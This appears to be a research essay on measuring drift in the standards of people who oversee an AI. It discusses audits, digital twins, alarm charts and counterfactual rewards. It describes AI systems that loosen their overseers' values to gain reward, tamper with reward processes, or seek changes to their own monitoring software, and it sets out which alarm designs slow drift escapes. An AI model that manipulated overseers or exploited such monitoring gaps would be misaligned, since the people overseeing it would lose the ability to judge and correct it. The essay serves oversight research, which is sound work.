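Among overseers who hadn't seen the reference cases before, those who worked with the AI approved 12 points more than those who didn't. Among overseers who had judged the cases at the start, the gap was 6 points. Judging the cases at the start therefore halved the measured effect of the AI, although it made no difference to overseers who didn't work with the AI.

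This could have happened because the overseers drifted by 12 points but repeated their old verdicts from memory, in which case the audit hides half of the drift. Or committing to a verdict at the start may have made them harder to persuade, in which case the audit protects them. The laboratory could test this by adding new cases to the final session, since the overseers would have no earlier verdicts on them to remember. If the overseers who had judged the reference set also showed a 6-point gap on the new cases, the first session probably did protect them.

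If 80 overseers split evenly into four groups, and approval rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference between the 12-point and 6-point gaps is 5.4 points. Detecting a 6-point difference four times in five would take about 500 people. A version that needs fewer people divides the cases instead. Each overseer judges a random half of the reference set at the start and all of it at the end, and the laboratory compares each person's judgments on the two halves. This shows how much overseers remember, but not whether the first session made them more careful on all cases.

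### When reference cases leak into training

Human verdicts on AI proposals are the kind of data developers use to train the next model. If the reference set gets into that data, the AI may learn the recorded verdicts and write justifications that favour them. Overseers who read these justifications every day would then learn the old answers to those cases, or to close copies of them, and their judgment would look steady in the audit even if their views on other cases had changed. An AI overseer trained on the set could reproduce the recorded verdicts directly.

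A laboratory can test for a leak by locking away a randomly chosen half of the reference set before training begins and leaving the other half where developers normally keep such data. If overseers later agree with the old verdicts on 90 per cent of the 500 available cases but only 82 per cent of the 500 locked ones, a leak is the likely explanation, because the gap is more than three times its standard error.

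Very high agreement is also suspicious, because the original overseers would have repeated only about 85 per cent of their verdicts. An AI overseer that agreed with 98 per cent of the archived verdicts would have to reproduce most of the mistakes among them, including approvals that the original overseers would have refused on another day.

### Cases that go out of date

A verdict can change because the world has changed. In 2020, NAEP's scorers rejudged answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. Some questions in NAEP's long-term tests dated from the late 1960s. When NAEP revised these tests in 2004, it replaced reading passages about outdated issues with more current ones.

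A question can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. NCES's *Treating Items as Different Across Assessment Years* gives changes in teaching or society as possible causes. Analysts look for questions on which pupils of similar overall ability do much better in one year than in another, then normally treat each year's version as a separate question. This removes the difference from the trend but doesn't explain it. NAEP's *Treatment of Items in the Scaling of the 2001 National U.S. History* lists seven questions that analysts separated this way. Six required long written answers, so a change in the scoring could have contributed. The seventh was multiple-choice, so scorers' judgment can't have been the cause.

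When a laboratory rejudges an old case, the verdict may change because the facts have changed or because the overseers have drifted. Suppose overseers once approved copying data to a company that thieves later broke into. Refusing the same request now is sensible, so the case no longer tests for drift. But overseers whose standards had slipped might also call an old refusal out of date, claiming that everyone now knows such requests are harmless. People who don't work with the AI should therefore decide which cases to retire before they see the new verdicts. The laboratory can also attach to each case the facts available at the time, although overseers can't forget what they have learned since.

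### What the old verdicts leave out

An archive contains only the kinds of case that overseers have already met. If the AI starts asking for permission to change the software that monitors it, the laboratory will have no old verdicts to check whether overseers have become too trusting of such requests. When scorers meet a new type of answer, NAEP adds notes to its scoring materials explaining how they applied the rules to it. A laboratory could do the same and add the new cases to the reference set, but it could measure drift on them only from that date.

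An overseer can also reach the same verdict for a different reason. Suppose an overseer once refused to let the AI copy a dataset because the data might leak, and now refuses because the copy costs too much. The audit would count the two verdicts as agreeing, but the overseer would now approve the copy if the AI found a cheaper server, even if the data might still leak. A laboratory has some chance of noticing the change if it stores a short written reason with each verdict and asks for one again at the audit.

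Like a comparison with holdouts, an audit misses errors that overseers made from the start. Suppose some overseers discover that a supplier they have always approved resells customer data, and they start refusing transfers to it. The audit will count this as drift, and retraining them to match the old verdicts would bring the error back. NAEP preserves its old standard because it wants to compare pupils across years, but a laboratory wants its overseers to be right, so when verdicts shift it should examine the cases before it retrains anyone.

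### Stored AI overseers

A snapshot of human overseers is only a record, so it can't show how the overseers of two years ago would have judged a new proposal. But when the overseer is an AI model, the laboratory can store the model itself, with its instructions and settings, and run it on any new case. Giving this month's proposals to both the old and new AI overseers avoids out-of-date cases and shows how the two models differ on requests that no archive contains. A fresh copy of the old model also has no memory of its previous session.

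A laboratory can rerun an old version of an AI overseer only if it controls the model. If it rents the overseer from another company, that company may change or withdraw the version in use, leaving the laboratory with only a record of past verdicts, as it would have for human overseers. The laboratory also needs to keep the surrounding software, because a change in the instructions or documents given to the model can alter a verdict even when the model is the same.

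False drift can also occur when a laboratory replaces an AI overseer. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same statistical issues arise when a new automated scoring engine replaces an old one, even if the new one is an improved version of the same engine. If the old and new AI overseers each misjudge 8 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, a sample of 100 old approvals and 100 old refusals will show the same 10-point fall as it did with people. Donoghue and Sgammato used simulated scores, so their evidence doesn't show how much real AI judges change from one version to the next. A laboratory would have to measure that at each replacement.

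Measuring the noise floor is also harder. A model that always gives its most probable answer will normally return the same verdict twice on identical text, so its noise floor appears to be zero. Its verdict may still change if someone rewords the proposal or reorders the facts. The laboratory can run the old model on several rewordings of each case and use the disagreement among its verdicts as the noise floor.

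When the two models disagree, a person still has to decide which is right, and the old one may simply be less capable. Agreement between them is weak evidence that both are sound, because developers may have trained both on verdicts from the same overseers, including some given after those overseers had begun to drift.

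## Gradual drift that every reference point shares

A holdout group or a set of old verdicts reveals drift only if it has not drifted too. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that his own profession had this problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists judged losses against the fish stocks it found at the start of its career, so the next generation began with smaller stocks as its baseline. If a stock fell by a fifth during each of five successive careers, no scientist would see more than a fifth of it disappear, but about two-thirds of the fish would be gone.

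Generations of overseers could be much shorter. If a third of a laboratory's overseers leave each year, 13 per cent of the original staff remain after five years. Recruits learn what an ordinary proposal looks like from the ones they see in their first weeks, and from colleagues whose standards may already have drifted.

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways people lose track of the past. In generational amnesia, younger people never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but believe things were always as they are now. A laboratory could deal with generational amnesia by showing recruits old cases. To check for personal amnesia, it could ask overseers what share of a given kind of proposal they refused two years ago, then compare their answers with the records.

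Papworth's group also argued that researchers need such records to diagnose the syndrome. If older people remember more fish than younger people do, researchers can't otherwise tell whether the young have lost knowledge or the old are misremembering.

### Evidence for the syndrome

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. Most asked fishers or farmers of different ages how their surroundings had changed. Older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they described a richer past or noticed more decline, in 55 of the 64 results that pointed clearly in one direction (86 per cent). Counting the 13 unclear results lowers the share to 71 per cent. The gap varied widely. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted species than the oldest, while some other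 studies found almost no difference.

The review has several weaknesses, most of which Soga and Gaston point out. They counted results without weighing them by size or quality, and the studies averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality. Researchers may not have published studies that found no difference between ages. Few studies had historical data, though Soga and Gaston think false memories had little effect because the environment really was deteriorating in almost all the places studied. Every study also questioned people at a single date instead of following the same population over time, so none could show a population's idea of normal changing.

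Other authors are also cautious. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, a review of 84 articles about people's knowledge of plants, found some evidence in 54 per cent of them, but most of it was anecdotal. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* describes the empirical evidence as scarce and adds a test that compared hundreds of British residents' answers about ten bird species with data on past populations. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), younger people were generally worse at recognising the changes, but knowledge and experience of nature helped close the gap. Recruits who study a laboratory's old cases might catch up in a similar way, though Soga and Gaston warn that giving people information often has small and short-lived effects.

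### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People's idea of normal can also move within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. For each county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that county and week. They then tested whether people commented less on an unusual temperature if their county had already had several such years.

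Unusual cold drew extra posts about the weather at first, but no longer did after more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. Unusual heat stopped drawing extra posts even sooner, although the estimates for heat were less precise.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to bother them. Overseers might likewise stop commenting on a risky habit of the AI while it was still risky. But the number of posts about a topic only indirectly measures what people consider normal, and news coverage may have influenced that number.

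### When bad proposals become rare

An overseer's standards can also shift because the AI improves. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant share did not change.

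Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did asking them to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The bonus may have helped a little, since the estimated effect was about 30 per cent smaller than for students who received neither the instruction nor the bonus offer. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

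In another of their experiments, which is closer to an overseer's work, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used scores from hundreds of online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, and the others did not.

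One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen, and partly by its rank among the other items. Suppose a proposal's risk is halfway between the safest and the most dangerous, and half of recent proposals are less risky. It scores 0.5 on both measures. If dangerous proposals become rare, so that 80 per cent of recent ones are less risky, its rank rises to 0.8 and the average of the two scores rises to 0.65. An overseer who refuses anything above 0.6 would have approved it at first but would now refuse it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour result in two experiments and found that the theory can predict its size and timing.

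Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, people often fail to report the few that appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent only because targets became rarer. Searchers could still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

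Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. When researchers tell people after each answer whether they were right, people become more reluctant to report a rare target. Without feedback, people either widen the category, as Levari's students did, or show little change. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, the widening without feedback was too weak to be statistically significant.

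Overseers rarely get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The feedback overseers do get may be lopsided, because nobody learns whether a refused proposal would have done harm, while an approval that causes no visible trouble looks correct. This could make overseers more lenient as bad proposals become rare, though Levari's results suggest they would become stricter. No experiment has tested which happens to people who supervise AI.

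A laboratory could limit both effects by planting bad proposals among the real ones. If 4 per cent of real proposals are bad, it would need to add 44 planted ones per 100 real ones to raise the share of bad proposals to a third, but only about seven to raise it to 10 per cent. Caruso and colleagues describe a less demanding method, in which searchers complete a short session with many targets and immediate feedback. This made them more willing to report targets, and the change lasted into later sessions where targets were rare.

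### Fixed and moving references

An organisation's baseline can shift if it compares each month with recent ones. Suppose overseers have approved 25 per cent of a fixed set of proposals for many months, and the rate then rises by one point a month. An alarm sounds when the gap between the current rate and a reference exceeds 3 points. The table shows the gap for three references.

| Month | Approval rate | Gap from last month | Gap from mean of previous five months | Gap from starting rate |
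|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 28% | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 29% | 1 | 2.8 | **4 (alarm)** |
| 5 | 30% | 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 24 | 49% | 1 | 3.0 | 24 |

The alarm that uses the fixed starting rate sounds in month 4. The alarms that use last month's rate and the five-month mean never sound, because the gap from last month is always 1 and the gap from the mean rises to 3 and stays there. After two years, the overseers approve nearly twice as many proposals as they did at the start.

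A longer moving average helps only if drift is fast enough. When the rate rises by g points a month, the gap from the mean of the previous n months settles at

g × (n + 1)/2.

With a six-month average, the gap settles at 3.5 and the alarm sounds in month 5. If drift were half as fast, the gap would settle at 1.75 and the alarm would never sound. With any moving average, drift below a certain speed can continue indefinitely without an alarm.

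Moore and colleagues found the same thing when they applied their estimate of people's moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Over this century the country becomes far hotter by the standards of 1981–2010, but only slightly hotter than what people would by then consider normal, and in 26 per cent of years it is colder than they would expect.

### Cumulative-sum charts

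Even a fixed reference can miss a small change if the laboratory looks at each month separately. A rate that rises by 2 points and stays there never exceeds a 3-point limit, except by chance. Cumulative-sum control charts, which quality engineers developed in the 1950s, detect such changes by adding up small excesses from month to month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − m − k).

Here x(t) is this month's approval rate, m is the starting rate, and k is a small allowance for chance variation. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum can detect falling approval in the same way.

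Suppose 60 overseers each judge two reference cases a day, unmarked among their ordinary work. In 20 working days they give 2,400 verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of their approval rate is about 0.9 points, rounded here to 1. Engineers often set k to half a standard error and h to four or five standard errors. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 4 and leaves out chance variation.

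| Change in approval rate | Alarm when one month is more than 3 points above the start | Cumulative-sum alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point a month | Month 4 | Month 3 |
| Rises by half a point a month | Month 7 | Month 5 |
| Rises by 2 points and stays there | Never | Month 3 |

With these settings, chance alone would set off the upward alarm about once in 28 years on average, provided the starting rate is accurate. If the true rate was 26 per cent and the laboratory measured it as 25, the alarm would go off after about eight months even though nobody had drifted. The laboratory should therefore use several months of verdicts to set the starting rate.

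Managers should not reset the chart without investigating why the rate has changed. If approval rises by 0.2 points a month, the sum passes the alarm threshold of 4 in month 9. If managers update the starting rate every six months "to reflect current practice", the sum never exceeds 1.6. Approval could then rise by 24 points in ten years without an alarm, because the reference rate would rise with it.

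### Common drift and the effect of exposure

A cumulative-sum chart shows that overseers have changed but not why. The change is the sum of common drift, C (the background trend in the earlier difference-in-differences calculation), and the effect of exposure, E. If no exposure has reached the holdouts, subtracting their change from the working overseers' change leaves only E.

Now imagine three laboratories where overseers and holdouts both rejudge the same archive.

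| Laboratory | Rise among working overseers (C + E) | Rise among holdouts (C) | Effect of exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 0 points | 12 points |
| B | 12 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| C | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |

A laboratory with only an archive sees a rise of 12 points in every case and cannot tell whether the AI caused it. Laboratory C seems to have no problem if it looks only at the difference between the groups, although its overseers now approve many proposals they would once have refused. A laboratory needs both methods to know how far its standards have moved and how much of that came from working with the AI.

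AI can cause common drift, for instance if chatbots change public attitudes that then reach both groups. Some of this drift might be moral progress.

The rarity of bad proposals also complicates the comparison. Suppose the AI improves until only 4 per cent of its proposals are bad, while a third of the human-written proposals that the holdouts review are bad. The working overseers may become stricter or more lenient than the holdouts simply because they see fewer bad cases. This is a real effect of working with the AI, but the laboratory could mistake it for an effect of the AI's arguments. If the laboratory gives both groups the same share of bad proposals, any effect of rarity cancels out of the comparison, though it would still show up in the archive.

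### Older texts and models trained on them

An archive measures drift only from the date the laboratory started it. Overseers who record their first verdicts in 2026 have lived with widely used chatbots for nearly four years, so some drift may already have happened. To measure earlier drift, a laboratory needs older written judgments.

Security manuals, court decisions and professional codes from before 2022 are one source of standards that chatbots cannot have influenced, and they often include reasons. A laboratory could check its archive against a 2015 manual's rules on who may copy customer data and count how many current approvals would break them. But manuals cover few cases exactly, and someone today has to decide how an old rule applies to a new proposal. The people who wrote them also may not represent everyone whose standards matter.

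A language model trained only on older text could evaluate any new proposal. Text written up to the end of 2021, for example, covers servers and data leaks but contains little chatbot writing. Someone would still have to check the training data, because web pages often carry the wrong date and people edit them later. Asking the model about events after 2021 would reveal some of the newer text that had slipped in, but a model that couldn't answer those questions might still reflect newer attitudes. Developers also usually teach a model to answer questions by giving it examples, and new examples could bring back the influence they had tried to exclude.

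Going back further makes the comparison harder. A model trained only on text from before 1900 would have far less to learn from, and none of that text would mention computer servers. The laboratory would have to translate a request to copy a dataset into, say, a clerk's request to copy a client's ledger for another firm, and the choice of analogy could decide the verdict. Surviving texts also come disproportionately from educated and powerful people, and the views people published may differ from what they would have approved in practice.

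A gap between such a model and current overseers may only mean that the model is less capable, as with a stored AI overseer. A change in the gap is more informative because the model stays the same, but like a change in archive verdicts, it combines common drift with the effect of exposure. To look for drift before the archive began, a laboratory could compare models trained on text up to 2005, 2013 and 2021. If the later models approved more proposals, standards might already have been loosening. But the mix of people writing online and the amount of available text also changed over those years, and either change could produce the same pattern.

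## Predicting what an unexposed overseer would say

A laboratory could try to predict what people unexposed to AI output would say, instead of keeping a group of people away from it. Nobody would have to give up AI for a year, and the predictions could cover proposals that no unexposed person has judged. The laboratory would have to build a model of the people to do this, whereas it can run a stored AI overseer again instead of predicting its answers.

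### Dai's filter

Wei Dai sketched such a model in an online debate about how people could protect themselves from messages an AI had optimised to change their beliefs. In his example, a friend's AI assistant would keep a model of what an uncompromised Wei Dai might naturally say. If he said things outside that range or at its edge, the assistant would treat them as possible evidence that an AI had manipulated him and was now using him to influence others. A laboratory could do the same for its overseers by training a model on the verdicts they gave before they worked with the AI, then flagging later verdicts that the model rates as unlikely.

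Dai thought the idea had serious problems. People change their minds by thinking and by talking to each other, so the model would have to predict honest changes too. Someone who reached an unexpected moral conclusion might hear from their own assistant that voicing it would get them blocked. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of mind the filters' models predicted. If the models were wrong at the start, people might never correct them, because an honest proposal to change a filter would look like an attack on it.

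The researcher he was debating preferred to predict the effect of each message directly. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so an equally capable defender can foresee its effect and discount it. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, and an overseer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. An approved proposal then has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If persuasive justifications raise the approval rates to 95 per cent for sound proposals and 60 per cent for unsound ones, that chance falls to 61 per cent. A defender who knows these rates will give the approval less weight, even though the overseer feels just as sure.

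Dai replied that on moral and philosophical questions, both the person and the assistant may be unable to find the error. An attacker could also write several natural-sounding messages and send only the most persuasive. The other researcher accepted that a defender who saw only that message might be unable to tell it from an honest argument that happened to be good. He expected a pattern to emerge over several messages, though.

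### Simulating particular people

Dai's filter requires a model that can predict one person's opinions. Researchers call such a model a digital twin when they build it from the person's real answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

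The researchers gave a language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate that person. They withheld the questions it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the share of survey questions on which each method matched the person's first answer. The revised version of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5 for the ordinary simulations.

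| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own retest consistency, so a score of 1.0 means the twin matched the person as well as the person matched themselves (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The best ordinary simulation scores 72.8 / 79.5 = 0.92, but always choosing the most common answer scores 0.75. The simulation therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency.

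A predictor can also score above 1.0. Under the flip model, an overseer whose verdicts depart from their settled views 8 per cent of the time matches their own earlier verdicts 85.3 per cent of the time, whereas a predictor that got every settled view right would match 92 per cent of the overseer's verdicts. A predictor that scored 1.0 would still be wrong about 8 per cent of the settled views.

The twins did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation that used both interview and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone (0.28). People's later choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. Approving a risky proposal may be more like these games, where choices had consequences, than like stating an opinion in a survey. In their interviews, people directly answered only about one survey question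 in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The most accurate model needed other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting, so a laboratory that copied it would have to ask unexposed people about every new kind of proposal.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran the same 19 new studies on the twins and the people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20. It was 0.145 for twins given only demographic details and 0.08 for a model given no information about the person. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not change the results much.

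Part of the disagreement with the Stanford work comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues tested, for each question, how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers. Park's team had earlier compared each person's answers with their twin's across questions, which also rewards a twin for predicting answers that almost everyone gives. Park and colleagues have since tested some of Peng's criticisms on their own data. Twins with only demographic details agreed with a generic simulation more often than with the person they represented (75 per cent against 61). Twins with interviews and surveys did the reverse (64 against 73). Richer information can therefore bring a twin closer to its person than to a generic simulation on survey questions, but Peng's twins also had a lot of information and remained closer to the generic model.

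A laboratory mainly wants to know how unexposed overseers would judge as a group. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking ten people. Adding more twins would not help, since their errors are mostly in the same direction. On that evidence, 20 living holdouts would be a better reference than hundreds of twins.

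Unusual overseers are especially hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), four language models read people's social media posts and completed a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. Predictions were best for people near the middle of each trait, and often stayed near the middle for people at the extremes. The models were older, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. But suppose the average overseer approves 25 per cent of proposals and one lenient overseer has always approved 45 per cent. If the lenient overseer's twin predicted 35 per cent, halfway between the two, the overseer would appear to have become 10 points more permissive without having changed.

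### A predictor with the AI's own leanings

The models that could stand in for unexposed overseers are the same kind of system as the AI whose influence the laboratory wants to measure. In Peng's studies, twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. Suppose unexposed overseers would approve 25 per cent of an AI's proposals, but their twins predict 30 per cent because they are biased towards technology. If the working overseers now approve 33 per cent, the laboratory will measure 3 percentage points of drift instead of 8.

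The laboratory could measure the twins' bias on cases that overseers judged before exposure, then subtract it. This correction works only if the bias is the same on new cases. Peng and colleagues found that twins reproduced the result of a famous experiment on default options but not that of a new experiment on the same effect, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. For new kinds of request, the laboratory has no pre-exposure verdicts to measure the bias against.

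Even an unbiased twin would raise many false alarms. If a twin disagreed with an unchanged overseer on 27 per cent of verdicts, as the best ordinary simulation did on survey answers, and 5 per cent of the overseer's views had changed, about one in eight flagged verdicts would reflect a real change.

The safest check is to have living holdouts judge some of the new cases, then correct the twins' approval rate by the average difference between the two on those cases. But at the twins' present accuracy, the laboratory may learn little more this way than it would from the holdouts alone. Suppose holdouts judge 200 new proposals and approve 27 per cent, which gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If twins that disagree with them 27 per cent of the time judge 2,000 proposals, and the laboratory corrects the twins' approval rate using the 200 shared cases, the standard error rises to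 3.8 points. Giving the twins less weight would avoid this loss, but could lower the error only to about 3.0 points. Twins that agreed with the holdouts as often as the holdouts agree with themselves would lower it to 2.9.

### Rewarding a system as an uninfluenced person would

Predictions of this kind can also go into training, where the aim is to stop the system from profiting when it changes its overseers. Developers usually reward a system according to the overseer's verdict, and its output can affect that verdict in two ways:

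system output → overseer's verdict

system output → overseer's values → overseer's verdict

Developers want the first line, in which better output gets a better verdict. In the second line, the output changes the standards the overseer uses to judge it.

A counterfactual reward is the score an output would get from a person the system had not influenced. Suppose an overseer would initially give a plain report 7 out of 10 and a reassuring but careless one 4. If reading the careless report loosens the overseer's standards, they may give it 9. Training on actual scores would then favour the careless report, while training on the counterfactual reward would favour the plain one.

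*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses systems that gain reward by interfering with the process that produces it. In one of its solutions, developers choose a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that should have little influence on the user. The system predicts what reward function the user's feedback would have produced under that policy, then uses that function to score the real results of its actions. In the diagram, this replaces the arrow from the actual overseer's values to the verdict with one from an imagined overseer's values.

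The system therefore has to learn how people's feedback responds to events, including events that never happened. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can if the same stable causes operate in the real and imagined worlds. They illustrate the method with a small grid in which an agent collects rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks until it visits the user, who corrects it to favour diamonds, but the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent would use those squares to make both objects valuable and collect everything. The counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds if it had followed a safe policy of going to the user and staying there, so it collects diamonds. The worked example has no human participants, and Everitt and colleagues call for practical algorithms and experiments.

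Everitt and colleagues also point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose a data leak leads overseers to tighten their standards, but no leak would have happened under the safe policy. The system would keep aiming for the looser standards. They propose designing the agent so that it has no reason to resist changes to its learning process. People can then switch it to following their current instructions if the predictions cause trouble.

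### Cutting the path through the overseer's values

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an overseer's values would be another. The system's training score then counts only the effects of its actions that do not pass through a delicate part, so the system gets no credit for effects it achieves by changing the overseer's values, directly or indirectly.

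The training calculation needs some values for the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources. Developers can simulate how the values would develop if the system followed a policy they trust, apply a rule for how values tend to develop on their own, or freeze the values at their starting point. Simulation is the most principled option but requires the most knowledge. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the effect along one causal path. Developers also need assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than with real people.

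Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, and a short path earns 10 but is blocked by a person. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with the new objective takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

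The other test simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three sources of values slowed the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. The method removes the system's incentive to change people but not its actual influence on them, so it protects them only if their values are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

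Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions, but they admit that this is hard to prove. The conspiracy-theory experiment described earlier suggests that an AI can change opinions a lot even when it hasn't been told to persuade anyone.

### Penalising changes that would not have happened anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, include the size of the change in users' preferences in a recommender's training score. They first train a model on past choices to estimate users' preferences and predict how these would change under a new recommender. They then predict how the preferences would change if the recommendations were random, which they call the natural shift.

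The system's score is the sum of three estimates of how well its chosen items suit the user. One uses the preferences the user has by then, the second uses those the user started with, and the third uses those the user would have had under random recommendations. Every arrow in the diagram remains, and the system still gains something by changing the user, but it loses on the other two estimates if it moves the user's preferences too far.

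Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users so that they would know the users' true preferences. Some preferences made users more predictable and so easier to engage, so a system that planned ahead had an incentive to push users towards those preferences. The table compares two such systems.

| Preferences used to score the recommended items | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
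| Those users had by then | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary system succeeded only by the standards it had itself produced. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

These figures are based on the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used their learned model of users instead, it ranked the systems correctly but overrated the ordinary one, giving it a total of 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It slightly underrated the penalised system (14.87 against 16.05). A laboratory that relied on such a model could underestimate the harm from the system that changes its overseers most. The laboratory would also have far less data to learn from, because it has only 60 overseers and a recommendation service can have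 a great many users. Carroll and colleagues warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways than those of the simulated users, partly because people's beliefs about the world change too.

### Choosing a baseline and leaving room for teaching

All three methods compare overseers with people who have had a different history, and developers have to choose that history. Random recommendations have no obvious counterpart for overseers, because reading randomly chosen AI proposals would still be exposure. In the earlier holdout example, the working overseers' approval rate rose 12 points. A penalty based on their starting values would count all 12 points, and one based on the holdouts' values would count 8.

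Safeguards that block an AI's influence on its overseers can also block the effect of teaching them something true. If an AI shows its overseers evidence that a supplier resells customer data, they will begin to refuse transfers to the supplier. A reward based on an overseer who had never seen the evidence would still favour the transfers.

Developers could treat only the overseer's values as delicate, so that new facts can still affect the overseer's verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues leave this division to the designer and call it a complicated ethical decision. It would also be hard to carry out, because it is rarely clear from a verdict whether the overseer's knowledge or values have changed, and new knowledge can change values. For example, an overseer who learns how often small leaks lead to identity theft may become stricter about all personal data.

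Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of acceptable shifts is likely to be complete. They treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate, and combine three scores to avoid a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Developers need a view on which influences on an overseer are legitimate before they can decide which of these errors to risk.

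## Rotating overseers

Rotation limits how long the AI has to change any one overseer, whereas counterfactual rewards try to remove its incentive to do so. Rotation could cap the AI's influence on each person and bring in a newcomer who may object to something the predecessor had come to accept. A schedule that serves one purpose can be bad for the other. If two overseers swap every week, the AI never gains much influence over either, but neither is away long enough to return with a fresh perspective.

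### A simple model of exposure

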